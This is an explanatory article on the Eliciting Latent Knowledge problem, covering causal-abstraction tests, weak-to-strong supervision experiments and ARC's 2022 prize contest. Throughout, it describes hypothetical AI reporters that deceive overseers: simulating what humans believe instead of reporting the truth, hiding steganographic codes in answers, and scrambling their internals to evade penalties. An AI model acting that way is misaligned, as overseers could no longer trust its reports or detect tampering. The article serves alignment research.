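The builder could also have one reporter make the edit and a different one answer the questions. The second reporter wouldn't necessarily be able to decode the first one's edits, but separately trained reporters might converge on the same code or learn to read each other's. And if the answers were wrong, the developers would know only that at least one of the reporters was bad.

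Even without a hidden message, the reporter could propose a larger edit that makes the theft visible in the footage. The human simulator would then report the theft correctly. Penalising large edits discourages this, but the gain from correct answers might outweigh the penalty. Requiring the footage to stay the same prevents these edits but not hidden messages.

### The same test in interpretability

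Interpretability researchers use interventions to test whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. The theory behind many of these tests is *causal abstraction*. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write its central condition as

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the simpler algorithm, and *i* is a change to the network. The function ω maps *i* to the matching change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. Under the condition, changing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as making the matching change to the algorithm. In ELK, *L* would be the predictor, *H* the human's model of the world, and τ the map that the direct translator uses.

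The main example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm first works out whether each pair matches, then compares the results. In a small network built by hand, two hidden units compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ represent the objects in the first pair. The two units are equal exactly when the pair matches, so the algorithm's variable for whether the first pair matches corresponds to a relation between the units, and neither unit represents it alone.

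Researchers usually test such claims with *interchange interventions*. They run the network on a base input and a source input, then copy the activations that supposedly represent a variable from the source run into the base run. Suppose only the second pair matches in the base input, so the answer is "no". If the first pair matches in the source input, copying over the variable for that pair should change the answer to "yes". *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

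In a trained network, a variable is often spread across many neurons. *Distributed alignment search* therefore learns where to make the swap. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that the method rotates both sets of activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back, without changing the network itself. Geiger and colleagues describe a study that found the matching-pairs algorithm in a trained network after this kind of rotation, but not in sets of individual neurons.

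### When any network fits any algorithm

A rotation is a very limited kind of map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions researchers can map any network to any algorithm for the task. The main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that each hidden state preserves all the information about the input, and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.

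Roughly, the map can identify the input from the hidden state, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and select a state that makes the network produce that output. The map performs the algorithm's computation itself, much as a reporter could recompute the footage from the predictor's inputs.

They also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. On the matching-pairs task, they compared maps based on individual neurons, linear maps and reversible neural networks. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer of a trained network, which seemed to show where the network kept its variables. With the most powerful maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. Those maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

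For the second task, they used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely.

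Some maps failed. One algorithm for the matching-pairs task copied the first object into its intermediate variable, and its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small. The non-linear maps for the language models also failed when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training.

This last failure suggests one way to defend causal abstraction. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore think generalization should play a crucial role in these analyses, and Geiger and colleagues also argue for judging such explanations by how well they generalize and predict. This defense is of limited help for ELK, because developers have labels only for questions that humans can answer, and a human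 simulator can generalize perfectly to new questions of that kind.

Another defence is to restrict the maps. Geiger and colleagues' definition had always depended on which maps are allowed, and they knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear one. But small recurrent networks do learn non-linear representations, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the map can be. In worst-case ELK, the breaker can respond to any fixed limit on complexity by choosing a predictor whose honest translation exceeds it.

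Even linear maps can produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron added to a language model to record whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron and this direction into one coordinate, so that swapping in the value from a sentence about a woman makes the verb plural.

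Suppose the neuron is −3 for a man and +3 for a woman, and the verb direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. Both sentences are singular, so the verb direction starts at −1 in each. The combined coordinate lies at 45° to both the neuron and the verb direction. Replacing its value in the man's sentence with its value from the woman's therefore adds half the difference between the neuron's values, or 3, to the verb direction, which moves from −1 to +2. The intervention seems to show that gender controls the verb, although the model never uses the neuron.

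The researchers found similar features in pretrained models when they trained linear maps on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. The fake signal in Demski's test works similarly, because the intervention connects parts of the system that aren't connected that way when it runs normally.

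## Training a sequence of reporters for stronger and stronger predictors

The penalties described so far apply to one reporter for one finished predictor, and the breaker usually defeats them by making that predictor very large. Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas won prizes in the 2022 contest for proposals that approach the large predictor gradually. Developers train predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N, each a little stronger than the last, and a reporter for each one, R₁, R₂, …, R_N. They don't penalise the complexity of the final reporter. Instead, they train each new reporter to minimise something like

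question-answering loss + λ*C*(R_k → R_k+1)

where *C* is the number of bits it takes to turn the old reporter into the new one.

The Alignment Research Center describes two hopes behind this strategy. The first is that direct translation is the simplest or fastest way to answer questions about a weak enough predictor, so R₁ will be honest. The second is that updating a translator for the next predictor always requires a smaller change than switching to human simulation. The switch requires at least some fixed number of bits, while developers can make each update smaller by putting more predictors in the sequence.

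Suppose a human simulator takes 100,000 bits to specify, a translator for M₁ takes 10,000, and each new predictor adds 5,000 bits to the translator. By M₁₀₀ the translator takes 505,000 bits, so training with an ordinary complexity penalty would select the human simulator. The new penalty applies only to the change from the previous reporter. At each step, updating the translator takes 5,000 bits while switching to the human simulator takes about 100,000, so the reporter stays honest.

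The switch could take far fewer bits if the reporter can reuse the predictor's model of people. In Christiano's example of a model with two heads, simulating a human that way took only 1,000 bits. Each update would then have to be smaller than 1,000 bits, and the developers would need about 500 predictors instead of 100.

Many machine-learning researchers hold an informal version of this view. They expect that a system made honest early in training will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates and becoming dishonest would take a larger one. Fine-tuning does tend to leave a model close to where it started, which acts as a mild penalty on change. The argument also assumes that labelling errors don't reward the larger update.

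### A new way of predicting

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, fundamentally different way of predicting the world, which ARC calls a *mode*. In the Game of Life, one mode could track objects, much as the humans do, and the other could track individual cells. There may be nothing in between. The predictor can still change smoothly from one to the other by averaging their forecasts:

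forecast = (1 − *w*) × object-based forecast + *w* × cell-based forecast

As training raises *w* from zero, the forecasts change gradually, but the direct translator needs a whole new dictionary as soon as it starts reading the cell-based mode. The table uses the same made-up size for the human simulator and assumes the new dictionary takes 500,000 bits.

| Predictor | Weight on cells (*w*) | Extra bits to translate | Extra bits to simulate a human | Reporter that training selects |
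|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 0% | 10,000 | 100,000 | Direct translator |
| M₂ | 10% | 500,000 | 100,000 | Translates the object-based mode, simulates a human for the cell-based mode |
| M₃ | 100% | 500,000 | 0 | Human simulator |

The translator needed nearly as many extra bits in the earlier example, but it could gain them over 99 small updates. Here it needs them all at once, and simulating a human for the new mode takes a fifth as many bits.

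The reporter for M₂ switches between translation and simulation depending on how the predictor represents the knowledge, which is the kind of result ARC expects. In the SmartVault, an older mode of the predictor might track robbers and ladders while a newer one tracks the camera's transistors. The reporter would still report a robber on a ladder, but it would miss an attack that only the newer mode represents. This is also a problem for the view that honest models stay honest. The reporter still gives the honest answers it gave before, so developers who retest it on old cases will find nothing wrong.

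Adding more predictors doesn't help, because a cell-based mode with a weight of 0.001% needs the same dictionary as one with a weight of 10%. The reporter could ignore the new mode for a while and lose little accuracy, but it would still need the whole dictionary to read the cells once they replaced the objects. A builder might hope that the new mode grows piece by piece and the translator grows alongside it, which may often happen in practice. The Game of Life is a bad case for this, because the rules for cells are short enough to learn almost at once, while the dictionary is too long to learn that quickly.

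A better reply is that the predictor may contain a translator. It might simulate most of the grid as objects and only the important regions as cells, in which case it has to convert gliders into cells whenever it needs more detail. The reporter could use the same translator in reverse to turn cells into objects, then describe the objects to people. Most of the 500,000 bits would already be in the predictor, so honest translation would again take only a small update.

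ARC answers that the counterexample already assumes translation is more complex than either mode. If each mode takes 50,000 bits, the dictionary takes five times as many as both modes together. One can then easily assume that using those bits to extend the new mode improves the predictor's forecasts more than a dictionary would, until the new mode replaces the old one. This assumption may often be false. A predictor with limited computation can't follow every cell in a large world, so it might need coarse descriptions nearly everywhere and have plenty of use for a translator. But the breaker needs only one plausible predictor for which a translator helps less than other uses of the same bits. Even a predictor that has a translator may translate only the objects that matter for its forecasts.

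### Weak models supervising strong ones

Experiments on language models have tested a related idea, in which a model learns from a weaker model's answers. In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors and large ones as stand-ins for AI that surpasses humans. The work came from OpenAI, and its lead author, Collin Burns, had also introduced contrast-consistent search. The experiments had three steps:

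1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. It makes many mistakes.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (best accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

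If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only imitated its supervisor would recover none of it.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of a chatbot's responses people prefer. They also tried *bootstrapping*, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for an even larger one. In the chess experiments, each chain had two intermediate models before the final student.

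| Task | Gap recovered by training directly on weak labels | Effect of bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Small improvement in preliminary tests |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size | Clear improvement, especially for larger students |
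| Preferred chatbot responses | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | None in preliminary tests |

Bootstrapping helped in chess because students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap the larger they were relative to their supervisors, so several small steps worked better than one large one. On the other tasks, a larger difference in size didn't reduce the share recovered, so there was less to gain from small steps.

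This supports the idea of a gradual sequence only indirectly. In the contest proposals, each reporter starts from the previous one and training penalises it for changing, whereas in bootstrapping each student is a separate model that receives only the previous model's labels, with no penalty for changing how it answers. Burns and colleagues also scored accuracy on questions with known answers, which doesn't show whether a student would translate or simulate when its supervisor couldn't tell the difference.

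### When the student can imitate its supervisor

Burns and colleagues recognised that a student might learn to predict its supervisor's answers, and compared this to the human simulator. They found some imitation in every task. In many cases, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 85%. They can agree on correct answers for at most 70% of questions, so the student must repeat the supervisor's mistake on at least 15%, which is half of the questions the supervisor gets wrong.

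When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's errors. On the language datasets, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

They reduced the imitation by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those contradict the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. Larger students also repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. This could be encouraging for ELK, but it could also mean that small models' errors were hard for these models to predict.

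Burns and colleagues varied how easily the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors. In one experiment, the supervisor was a simple classifier that used some of the features available to the student, so the student could copy it exactly and did little better than the supervisor. When the researchers instead added the same number of errors at random, the student couldn't predict them and became much more accurate than its labels.

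In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt stating the supervisor's answer. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%, or from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence term. This result is the closest to the counterexamples in ELK, because the student had the knowledge to do better but learned the easier policy of repeating its supervisor. Copying an answer from the prompt is far easier than simulating a person, so the result doesn't show how much imitation to expect when imitation requires simulation.

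Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their main results might be too optimistic. The first concerns imitation. Their students had no special training in predicting small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. The second is that the students had read a lot of human writing, which may have contained many of the answers, but nobody will have written down the answers to questions that only a superhuman model can answer.

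They checked the second concern with two image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. They trained these models on labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The stronger model reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so it recovered about 42% of the gap. Labels from a weaker model can therefore bring out knowledge that a model learned without seeing it described in words, at least for recognising everyday objects.

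### Which errors a student copies

Later work has tried to explain when a student surpasses its supervisor, and much of it points to errors that the student can't or doesn't copy. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes an earlier theory in which the effect occurs when the strong model is unable to fit the weak model's mistakes. Other theories use the *misfit*, meaning how much the student's predictions differ from the labels it learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises their main result as

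student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

where ε is a remainder that is small under favourable conditions. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit 0.12 and ε 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has no misfit, so the inequality promises it no improvement. These analyses often assume that the student is able to represent the correct answers, and they don't explain why it usually has to be larger than the teacher.

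This explanation is discouraging for ELK because whatever prevented these students from copying their supervisors may not prevent a reporter from simulating people. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations, including stronger regularization of the student and stopping its training before it learns the teacher's errors. The paper also studies the effect of the number of examples the teacher labels. If students do better partly because they see too few labels to learn the errors, collecting more labels could increase imitation.

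Bootstrapping may reduce the harm when the supervisor lacks relevant knowledge. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) measured how strong models misbehave in cases that their weak supervisors don't know about, using Mistral-7B as the final student. Adding an intermediate model consistently reduced this misbehaviour but didn't eliminate it. The paper suggests that the intermediate model knows about some of the cases that the weak one misses. The same limit applies to a sequence of reporters, because no earlier model knows about a theft that only the last predictor represents.

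*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that training a strong model to imitate a weak one holds it to less capable behavior and damages abilities it already has. The paper instead applies the difference between a better and a worse weak model to the strong model. Developers might hope to transfer honesty in the same way, using the difference between an honest and a dishonest reporter for a weak predictor. But that difference would not include a way to translate into human terms any mode of reasoning that the weak predictor lacks.

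A supervisor's accuracy also doesn't determine how much a student learns from it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) analyses students that can pass on only part of their supervisors' errors. Students differ in which errors they inherit, so the best supervisor for one may not be the best for another, even if the supervisors' overall accuracy stays the same. In ELK the supervisors are people, and a predictor trained on human writing may be able to represent nearly all of their errors.

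## The 2022 prize contest and the strategies it added

The proposals for sequences of reporters were entries to a contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held in January and February 2022. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy, with a deadline of 15 February. To earn $5,000, an entry had to handle every counterexample ARC had published so far, so that the breaker would need to assume something new about the world to defeat it. It didn't have to solve ELK. An idea that ARC hadn't considered could earn $50,000 if it looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. If ARC posted another counterexample in the comments during the contest, later entries had to handle it too.

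An entry had to work even in a world that combined the features of all the counterexamples, which was harder than handling them one at a time. Such a world might have an enormous predictor that is still simple to describe, a human who is easy to simulate, and tampering that no later experiment exposes. An entrant could also argue that some of these features can't occur together. ARC suspected that better data alone wouldn't be enough, and recommended adding a loss term that depends on the model's internal structure. Entries that only penalised behaviour would face a higher standard. ARC thought that if one of those succeeded, it would most likely do so by making the loss too computationally difficult to cheat, perhaps with the AI's own help.

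### The winners

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first judged the entries it had received before 14 January. According to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, including $20,000 to Sam Marks. ARC counted eight winners, but its list has only seven names, with Jacob Hilton's appearing twice. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board.

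The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals by the end of the contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. The total probably includes the first round, because ARC reports January and February together and several first-round winners appear again in its final list. It probably excludes another $11,000 that ARC gave to David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit for ideas they had proposed before the contest. Three of those four awards were below $5,000, the smallest contest prize apart from the honourable mentions.

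The table lists the families of strategies that ARC discussed under its prizes. It didn't name anyone for the last one.

| Strategy | Entrants | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to another AI | Cunningham, Dunkerley, Fuisz, Huebner, Karnofsky, Krasheninnikov, Lucassen, Maxwell, Mills, Payor, Phuong, Robinson, Schouten, Shulman, Skade; Krakovna, Varma and Kumar (jointly) | The reporter hides a message in details that the footage leaves open |
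| Limit how many activations the reporter depends on | Chen, Hilton, Karnofsky, Ruthenis, Shakhova, Wang | Predicting what people will believe can take fewer activations than finding the truth |
| Compress the predictor's latent state | Jermyn and Schiefer (jointly); "P" | The compressor simulates a human |
| Require continuous answers | Marks | A small change in the latent state can mean a large change in the world |
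| Use the reporter to intervene on the predictor | Demski | The reporter reads the intervention as a coded message |
| Train a sequence of reporters | Barnes and Thomas (jointly); Patel; Shiller | The predictor gains a new way of predicting |
| Have the predictor use a human model | Not named | The predictor runs its own calculations inside an invented scene |

### A reporter that helps another AI

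The largest group of winners proposed rewarding a reporter for giving answers that another AI can use. An honest reporter should be good at this because it reveals things that the footage doesn't. Developers can't simply reward answers that vary with the latent state, because a reporter can earn that reward by using the latent state as a random seed. The entrants hoped that random answers would be of little use to anyone. The most common version works like this:

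1. Run the predictor on an input.
2. Let a second AI question the reporter.
3. Have the second AI use the answers to guess the predictor's activations.
4. Reward the reporter for the accuracy of those guesses, as well as for matching the training labels.

In other versions, the second AI forecasts later observations or performs a physical task, such as defending the sensors or tampering with them.

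Suppose the same footage is equally likely to follow a theft or an uneventful day. An honest answer reveals which one happened, so the second AI can better guess the activations. The human simulator answers "safe" in both cases, which gives the second AI no information beyond the footage. A random-seed reporter's answer contains information about the activations in principle, but extracting it could take far more computation than the second AI has.

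The breaker's reply is *steganography*, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. If a reporter has 16 ways to phrase "yes", its choice of phrase can carry four bits about the activations without changing the meaning. A reporter can also hide information in its answers to questions that people are unsure about, because these questions never appear in the training data. If the true answer to each of 100 unrelated questions of this kind is "no" 99% of the time, honest answers would carry only about eight bits in total, because they are so predictable. Answers made up to serve as a code could carry 100 bits. ARC thinks channels like these are essentially always available, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that they defeat.

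Many entrants had tried to close these channels. Some removed the phrasing or restricted the reporter to a small set of answers. Others required its answers to be consistent, so it couldn't make up each one separately.

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar built the incentive into the predictor. Their predictor, which forecasts the rest of the video, has to get its information by questioning the reporter in natural language. If the reporter only simulates a human, the forecasts get worse wherever a good forecast requires more understanding than people have. Developers would also train the reporter on questions that humans had answered, to keep its language close to normal usage. To discourage hidden messages, they would penalise answers that are long, unpredictable or unlike anything a person would say. With the 100 questions above, the penalty on unpredictability would count against the made-up answers.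 However, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar accepted that such penalties don't address steganography in general.

Their design might also make the predictor less competitive, since it has to express its information in human terms. They thought the loss might be small if a high-level summary, such as whether the diamond is in the room, were enough for a good forecast. In the cases that worry ARC, the most accurate predictor uses concepts that people don't have, so a summary in human terms would leave out much of its information.

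In the harder counterexample, the reporter gives consistent, normally phrased answers that describe a complete world a viewer would find believable, but it selects that world so that its details encode the activations. In ARC's extreme example, the code uses what is happening on the dark side of the moon, which is unrelated to the other questions. Developers could easily leave such questions out, but if tampering is possible, the footage also leaves open who entered the vault, how they got in and whether they took anything. If 1,024 different stories fit the footage, the choice among them can carry ten bits. The reporter can then use its answer about whether there was tampering as part of the code, regardless of what happened.

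The reporter can encode a message in a story only if it can find a suitable story without too much computation. Each detail limits the others, so the reporter might have to search through a huge number of stories to find one that is believable and encodes the right message. ARC grants that there may be no practical way to do this in general, but it can imagine cases where there is. These entries won prizes because ARC regarded the reporter's ability to find such a story efficiently as a substantial new assumption.

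A builder could respond by training several pairs of AIs separately and having each second AI read the other pairs' reporters. The pairs would probably use different codes, so at first the second AIs could use only the ordinary meaning of the other pairs' answers. But the developers would have to train the AIs on one another's answers, which could teach them a shared code.

### Why helping a human is worse

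Developers could replace the second AI with a person and reward the reporter when its answers help that person predict what the camera will show next. This might seem safer because people are less likely than a specially trained AI to learn a secret code.

Judging a reporter by how well its answers help a person predict later footage favours the human simulator. Suppose that a robber has stolen the diamond and rigged the camera to keep showing it on its pedestal. The direct translator says that the diamond is gone, so the person wrongly predicts footage of an empty pedestal. The human simulator says that the diamond is safe, so the person correctly predicts more footage of a diamond. The simulator bases its answers on the predictor's forecast of all the later footage, so they describe a world that works as the person expects and would produce that footage.

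The Alignment Research Center notes that a simulator needs more computation if it has to fit future observations. Developers could try to use this to select against the simulator, but they would face the same problem as with a penalty on late variables. The predictor may be able to compute that tampering will succeed before it computes what really happened.

### Compressing the latent state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, as well as the anonymous entrant "P", proposed compressing the latent state before the reporter sees it. Another model, the compressor, turns the latent state into a short code *Z* that is enough to answer a large set of questions *S*. Developers could either make *Z* as small as possible or penalise it whenever another AI can use it to reconstruct the observations.

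In the robbery, *Z* might record that someone carried the diamond out of the building, but not what each frame of the video looked like. The reporter could then answer honestly but would have too little information about the footage to simulate a viewer. Limiting the reporter to a few activations has a similar purpose, but compression doesn't require each fact to have a fixed place in the predictor, because the compressor can combine information from many activations.

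The breaker's counterexample is a compressor that does the human simulation itself. It works out what a viewer would believe, groups possible worlds by their answers to the questions in *S*, and gives the most believable groups the shortest codes. For example, the answers for an uneventful day might get the code 0, and those for a visible robbery 1101. After a perfectly hidden theft, a viewer would believe nothing had happened, so the compressor would probably output 0, and the reporter would only have to look up the corresponding answers.

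This code is very short and reveals nothing about the footage beyond what the answers imply. It is shorter than any code that leaves the translation to the reporter, because such a code would have to include details of the latent state that mean nothing to people. An honest compressor could do the translation itself and store the true answers about as briefly. But then the developers would again have to get a model, this time the compressor, to translate instead of simulating a human.

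The dishonest compressor may need too much computation, since the simplest way to build the code is to go through every possible world and calculate how plausible a human would find it. A better method might approximate the best code with little computation, and ARC knows of tricks that do this in some settings. ARC awarded prizes here because the breaker has to assume that such a trick is available. Even so, ARC thinks that compression makes a bad reporter's job harder.

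### Giving a human model work to do

Other entrants wanted honest translation to reduce the predictor's work. For example, Turner's *ELK Proposal* suggests making the predictor think through a simulated human. In ARC's version, the predictor consults another AI partway through its forecast. That AI does inference in the human's model of the world, possibly much better than any person could.

Hubinger's imaginary cameras defeated Turner's design, but ARC's counterexample exploits the helper more directly. Suppose the predictor needs the result of a long calculation *C*. It describes a room in which a computer is running *C*, and makes everything that happens next depend on the computer's output. The helper has to do the calculation to work out what happens next. The predictor then reads the result and continues its forecast.

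If the helper spends nearly all its time on *C*, this is close to the best possible use of it, but the scene it is thinking about has almost no connection to the vault. Asking the helper about the diamond would reveal only what the predictor put in the invented room.

Developers can train the system to give correct answers about situations that people understand, so the invented scene would also have to contain those answers, but the rest of the scene could still be false. One commenter on Turner's proposal described a simpler trick, in which the AI shows the simulated human several video clips and asks which looks most realistic. This would help with the forecast without revealing what the AI thinks has happened to the diamond. Turner agreed that his design allowed tricks like this.

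Turner also thought that even a helpful AI might have to mislead the human model, because people make mistakes and a true description may not lead them to the most useful conclusion. If a person always overestimates how far a thrown object will travel, the AI could get a better result by understating the object's speed. It could instead describe the speed honestly and correct the person's conclusions afterwards, but Turner wasn't sure that this would always be enough. Perfect inference in the human's net would remove many of these errors, but he thought that relying on it would make the method less likely to work for real people, whose thinking may not fit neatly into a Bayes net.

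### Scrambled simulators

Some entrants tried to identify the human simulator by what it contains. It has to include a model of how people think, so someone with access to its internals should be able to reuse that model to predict human behaviour. Developers could train another AI to make such predictions from the reporter's activations, and penalise the reporter if that AI succeeded. They could also measure how much the reporter would have to change to predict people well, or compare its structure with that of a model known to predict people.

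The test needs to cover behaviour other than giving correct answers, because an honest reporter can predict correct answers too. Developers could use questions that people are unsure about, which aren't in the training data, or ask how confident a person would be in each answer.

ARC's counterexample is a reporter that simulates a human but has been scrambled so that nobody can reuse its parts. Unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, in which case having access to it wouldn't help. Cryptographers study an extreme form of scrambling called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which preserves a program's outputs but makes its code almost useless to anyone trying to adapt it. ARC says that many people consider this possible, but that much simpler kinds of scrambling would defeat the contest proposals.

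Scrambling makes a program larger and slower, but the breaker can choose a case where the human simulator is still faster than the honest translator after scrambling. Suppose simulating a human takes 10⁹ operations, honest translation takes 10¹⁵, and scrambling makes a program 1,000 times slower. The scrambled simulator then takes 10¹² operations, which is 1,000 times fewer than the translator takes.

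The loss penalises a simulator whose parts are easy to reuse, so it would push gradient descent towards a scrambled program, even if such a program is unlikely to arise by accident. ARC had told entrants to expect this kind of counterexample, in which a model learns whatever gets the lowest loss. Nobody has shown that training would find such a program, but under worst-case analysis the builder would have to show that it couldn't. In practice, the penalty might still make human simulation much harder to learn.

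Christiano and colleagues had suggested penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. Two entries tried to repair this penalty, but the same trick defeats both. ARC gave honourable mentions to the best entries based on these ideas.

### How ARC and the participants judged it

The number and quality of the entries surprised the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals were more similar than it had expected. ARC had said from the start that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, so the overlap needn't mean that the contest failed.

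The agreement between entrants is only weak evidence that they had found most of the promising strategies, because they had all read the same document, in which ARC explained the existing strategies and said which directions it thought more promising. The prizes also don't rank the strategies by how well they would work. ARC decided between a prize and an honourable mention largely by whether the breaker needed a new assumption, even if the old assumptions were unlikely to hold in practice. It also admitted that it had made many judgement calls, used slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made mistakes that it wouldn't have time to correct.

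In the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, an entrant who hadn't won said they had spent a lot of time on what seemed to be dead ends, but had also learned some basics of modern machine learning. Dalrymple estimated that he would have been about half as likely to think of his idea without reading a comment by Scott Viteri, and he had asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of his earlier $5,000 prize, which he believed it had done. Viteri later won $10,000 for his own proposal.

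Another participant later reviewed the contest's effects in a comment on the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the ELK report. The reviewer wrote that many junior researchers had used ELK to find out for the first time whether theoretical alignment research suited them. In Berkeley, people organised weekend retreats about it and discussed strategies over meals. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with the problem, and quite plausibly more than 500. The reviewer most valued watching the builder and breaker at work.

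The same reviewer thought that so much attention to one problem might have reduced independent thinking. Many people were also unsure how ELK fitted into a larger plan. They asked whether it was the whole alignment problem, where the predictor would come from, and whether a reporter able to understand a superintelligent predictor would itself be dangerous. The reviewer thought ARC should have explained more of this in the original report because the contest strongly influenced new researchers.

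Other reviewers were more positive about the report's influence. One considered it among the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community. Another valued the contest's focus on a single problem because it gave people a better idea of how quickly research in the area progresses. That reviewer knew of nobody who had solved ELK yet.

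## Narrower questions and the detection of unusual causes

ARC's contest asked only for narrow elicitation, meaning clear answers to questions that already make sense to people, but ARC still had a counterexample to every family of strategies in the contest. ARC based this restriction on an argument that such answers could be enough to make powerful AI safe. Developers could instead give up on answers and seek only an alarm that goes off when the diamond appears on camera for an unusual reason.

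### What a narrow answer has to settle

In narrow elicitation, Christiano and colleagues don't require the reporter to teach people new concepts, even though important things may happen that people have no way to ask about.

The most important questions are about why things look the way they do. Suppose an AI predicts footage of people who seem safe and well. The expected explanation is that the AI kept them safe, they went on with their lives, and working cameras recorded them. But the same footage could come from a camera pointed at a video, from robots built to look human, or from actors trained to seem happy. In those cases the camera could have shown almost anything, and the footage looks normal only because someone deliberately made it look that way.

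Christiano and colleagues test the definition on several borderline cases. In one, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. People have no explanation for the 7 beyond chance, so the reporter may call it random. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People would explain this answer by saying that Bob learned it and is giving it honestly. If somebody has replaced the relevant part of his brain with a machine that makes him say "Paris", the reporter would clearly be wrong to say that he gave the answer because he learned it in school.

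An AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields may have no single object that corresponds to a chair. It should still say that the chair at 7:06 is the one from 7:05, because this explains why the two look alike. If somebody swapped the chair for a matching one in between, or replaced it piece by piece, it would be clearly wrong to say that the chair had just been standing there. Whether the rebuilt chair counts as "the same" can stay open. Similarly, the ship of Theseus, whose parts people replace over many years, keeps its appearance because people choose similar parts. The reporter has to distinguish this from the case in which nobody touched the ship.

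People's concepts may also be mistaken. Suppose they blame flu on miasma, or bad air, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because people use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. It shouldn't say this if the guests fell ill because a poisoner got hold of the guest list. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't accept this case as a counterexample to a training strategy, because the idea of miasma is too vague to support clear answers.

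In the last case, an AI makes a strawberry from scratch. The important fact is its origin, as with the strawberry replica in ARC's later work. The reporter must not say that the object grew on a plant, but it doesn't have to decide whether the object counts as a strawberry.

In each case, the reporter has to distinguish the causal history people expect from every other history that would look the same. It doesn't have to describe the other history, so "It happened by chance" is enough, because someone who expected an ordinary explanation would then know that something was wrong. This narrower task doesn't weaken the earlier counterexamples, since a human simulator reports the expected history whenever the footage fits it.

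### Leaving the hard questions for later

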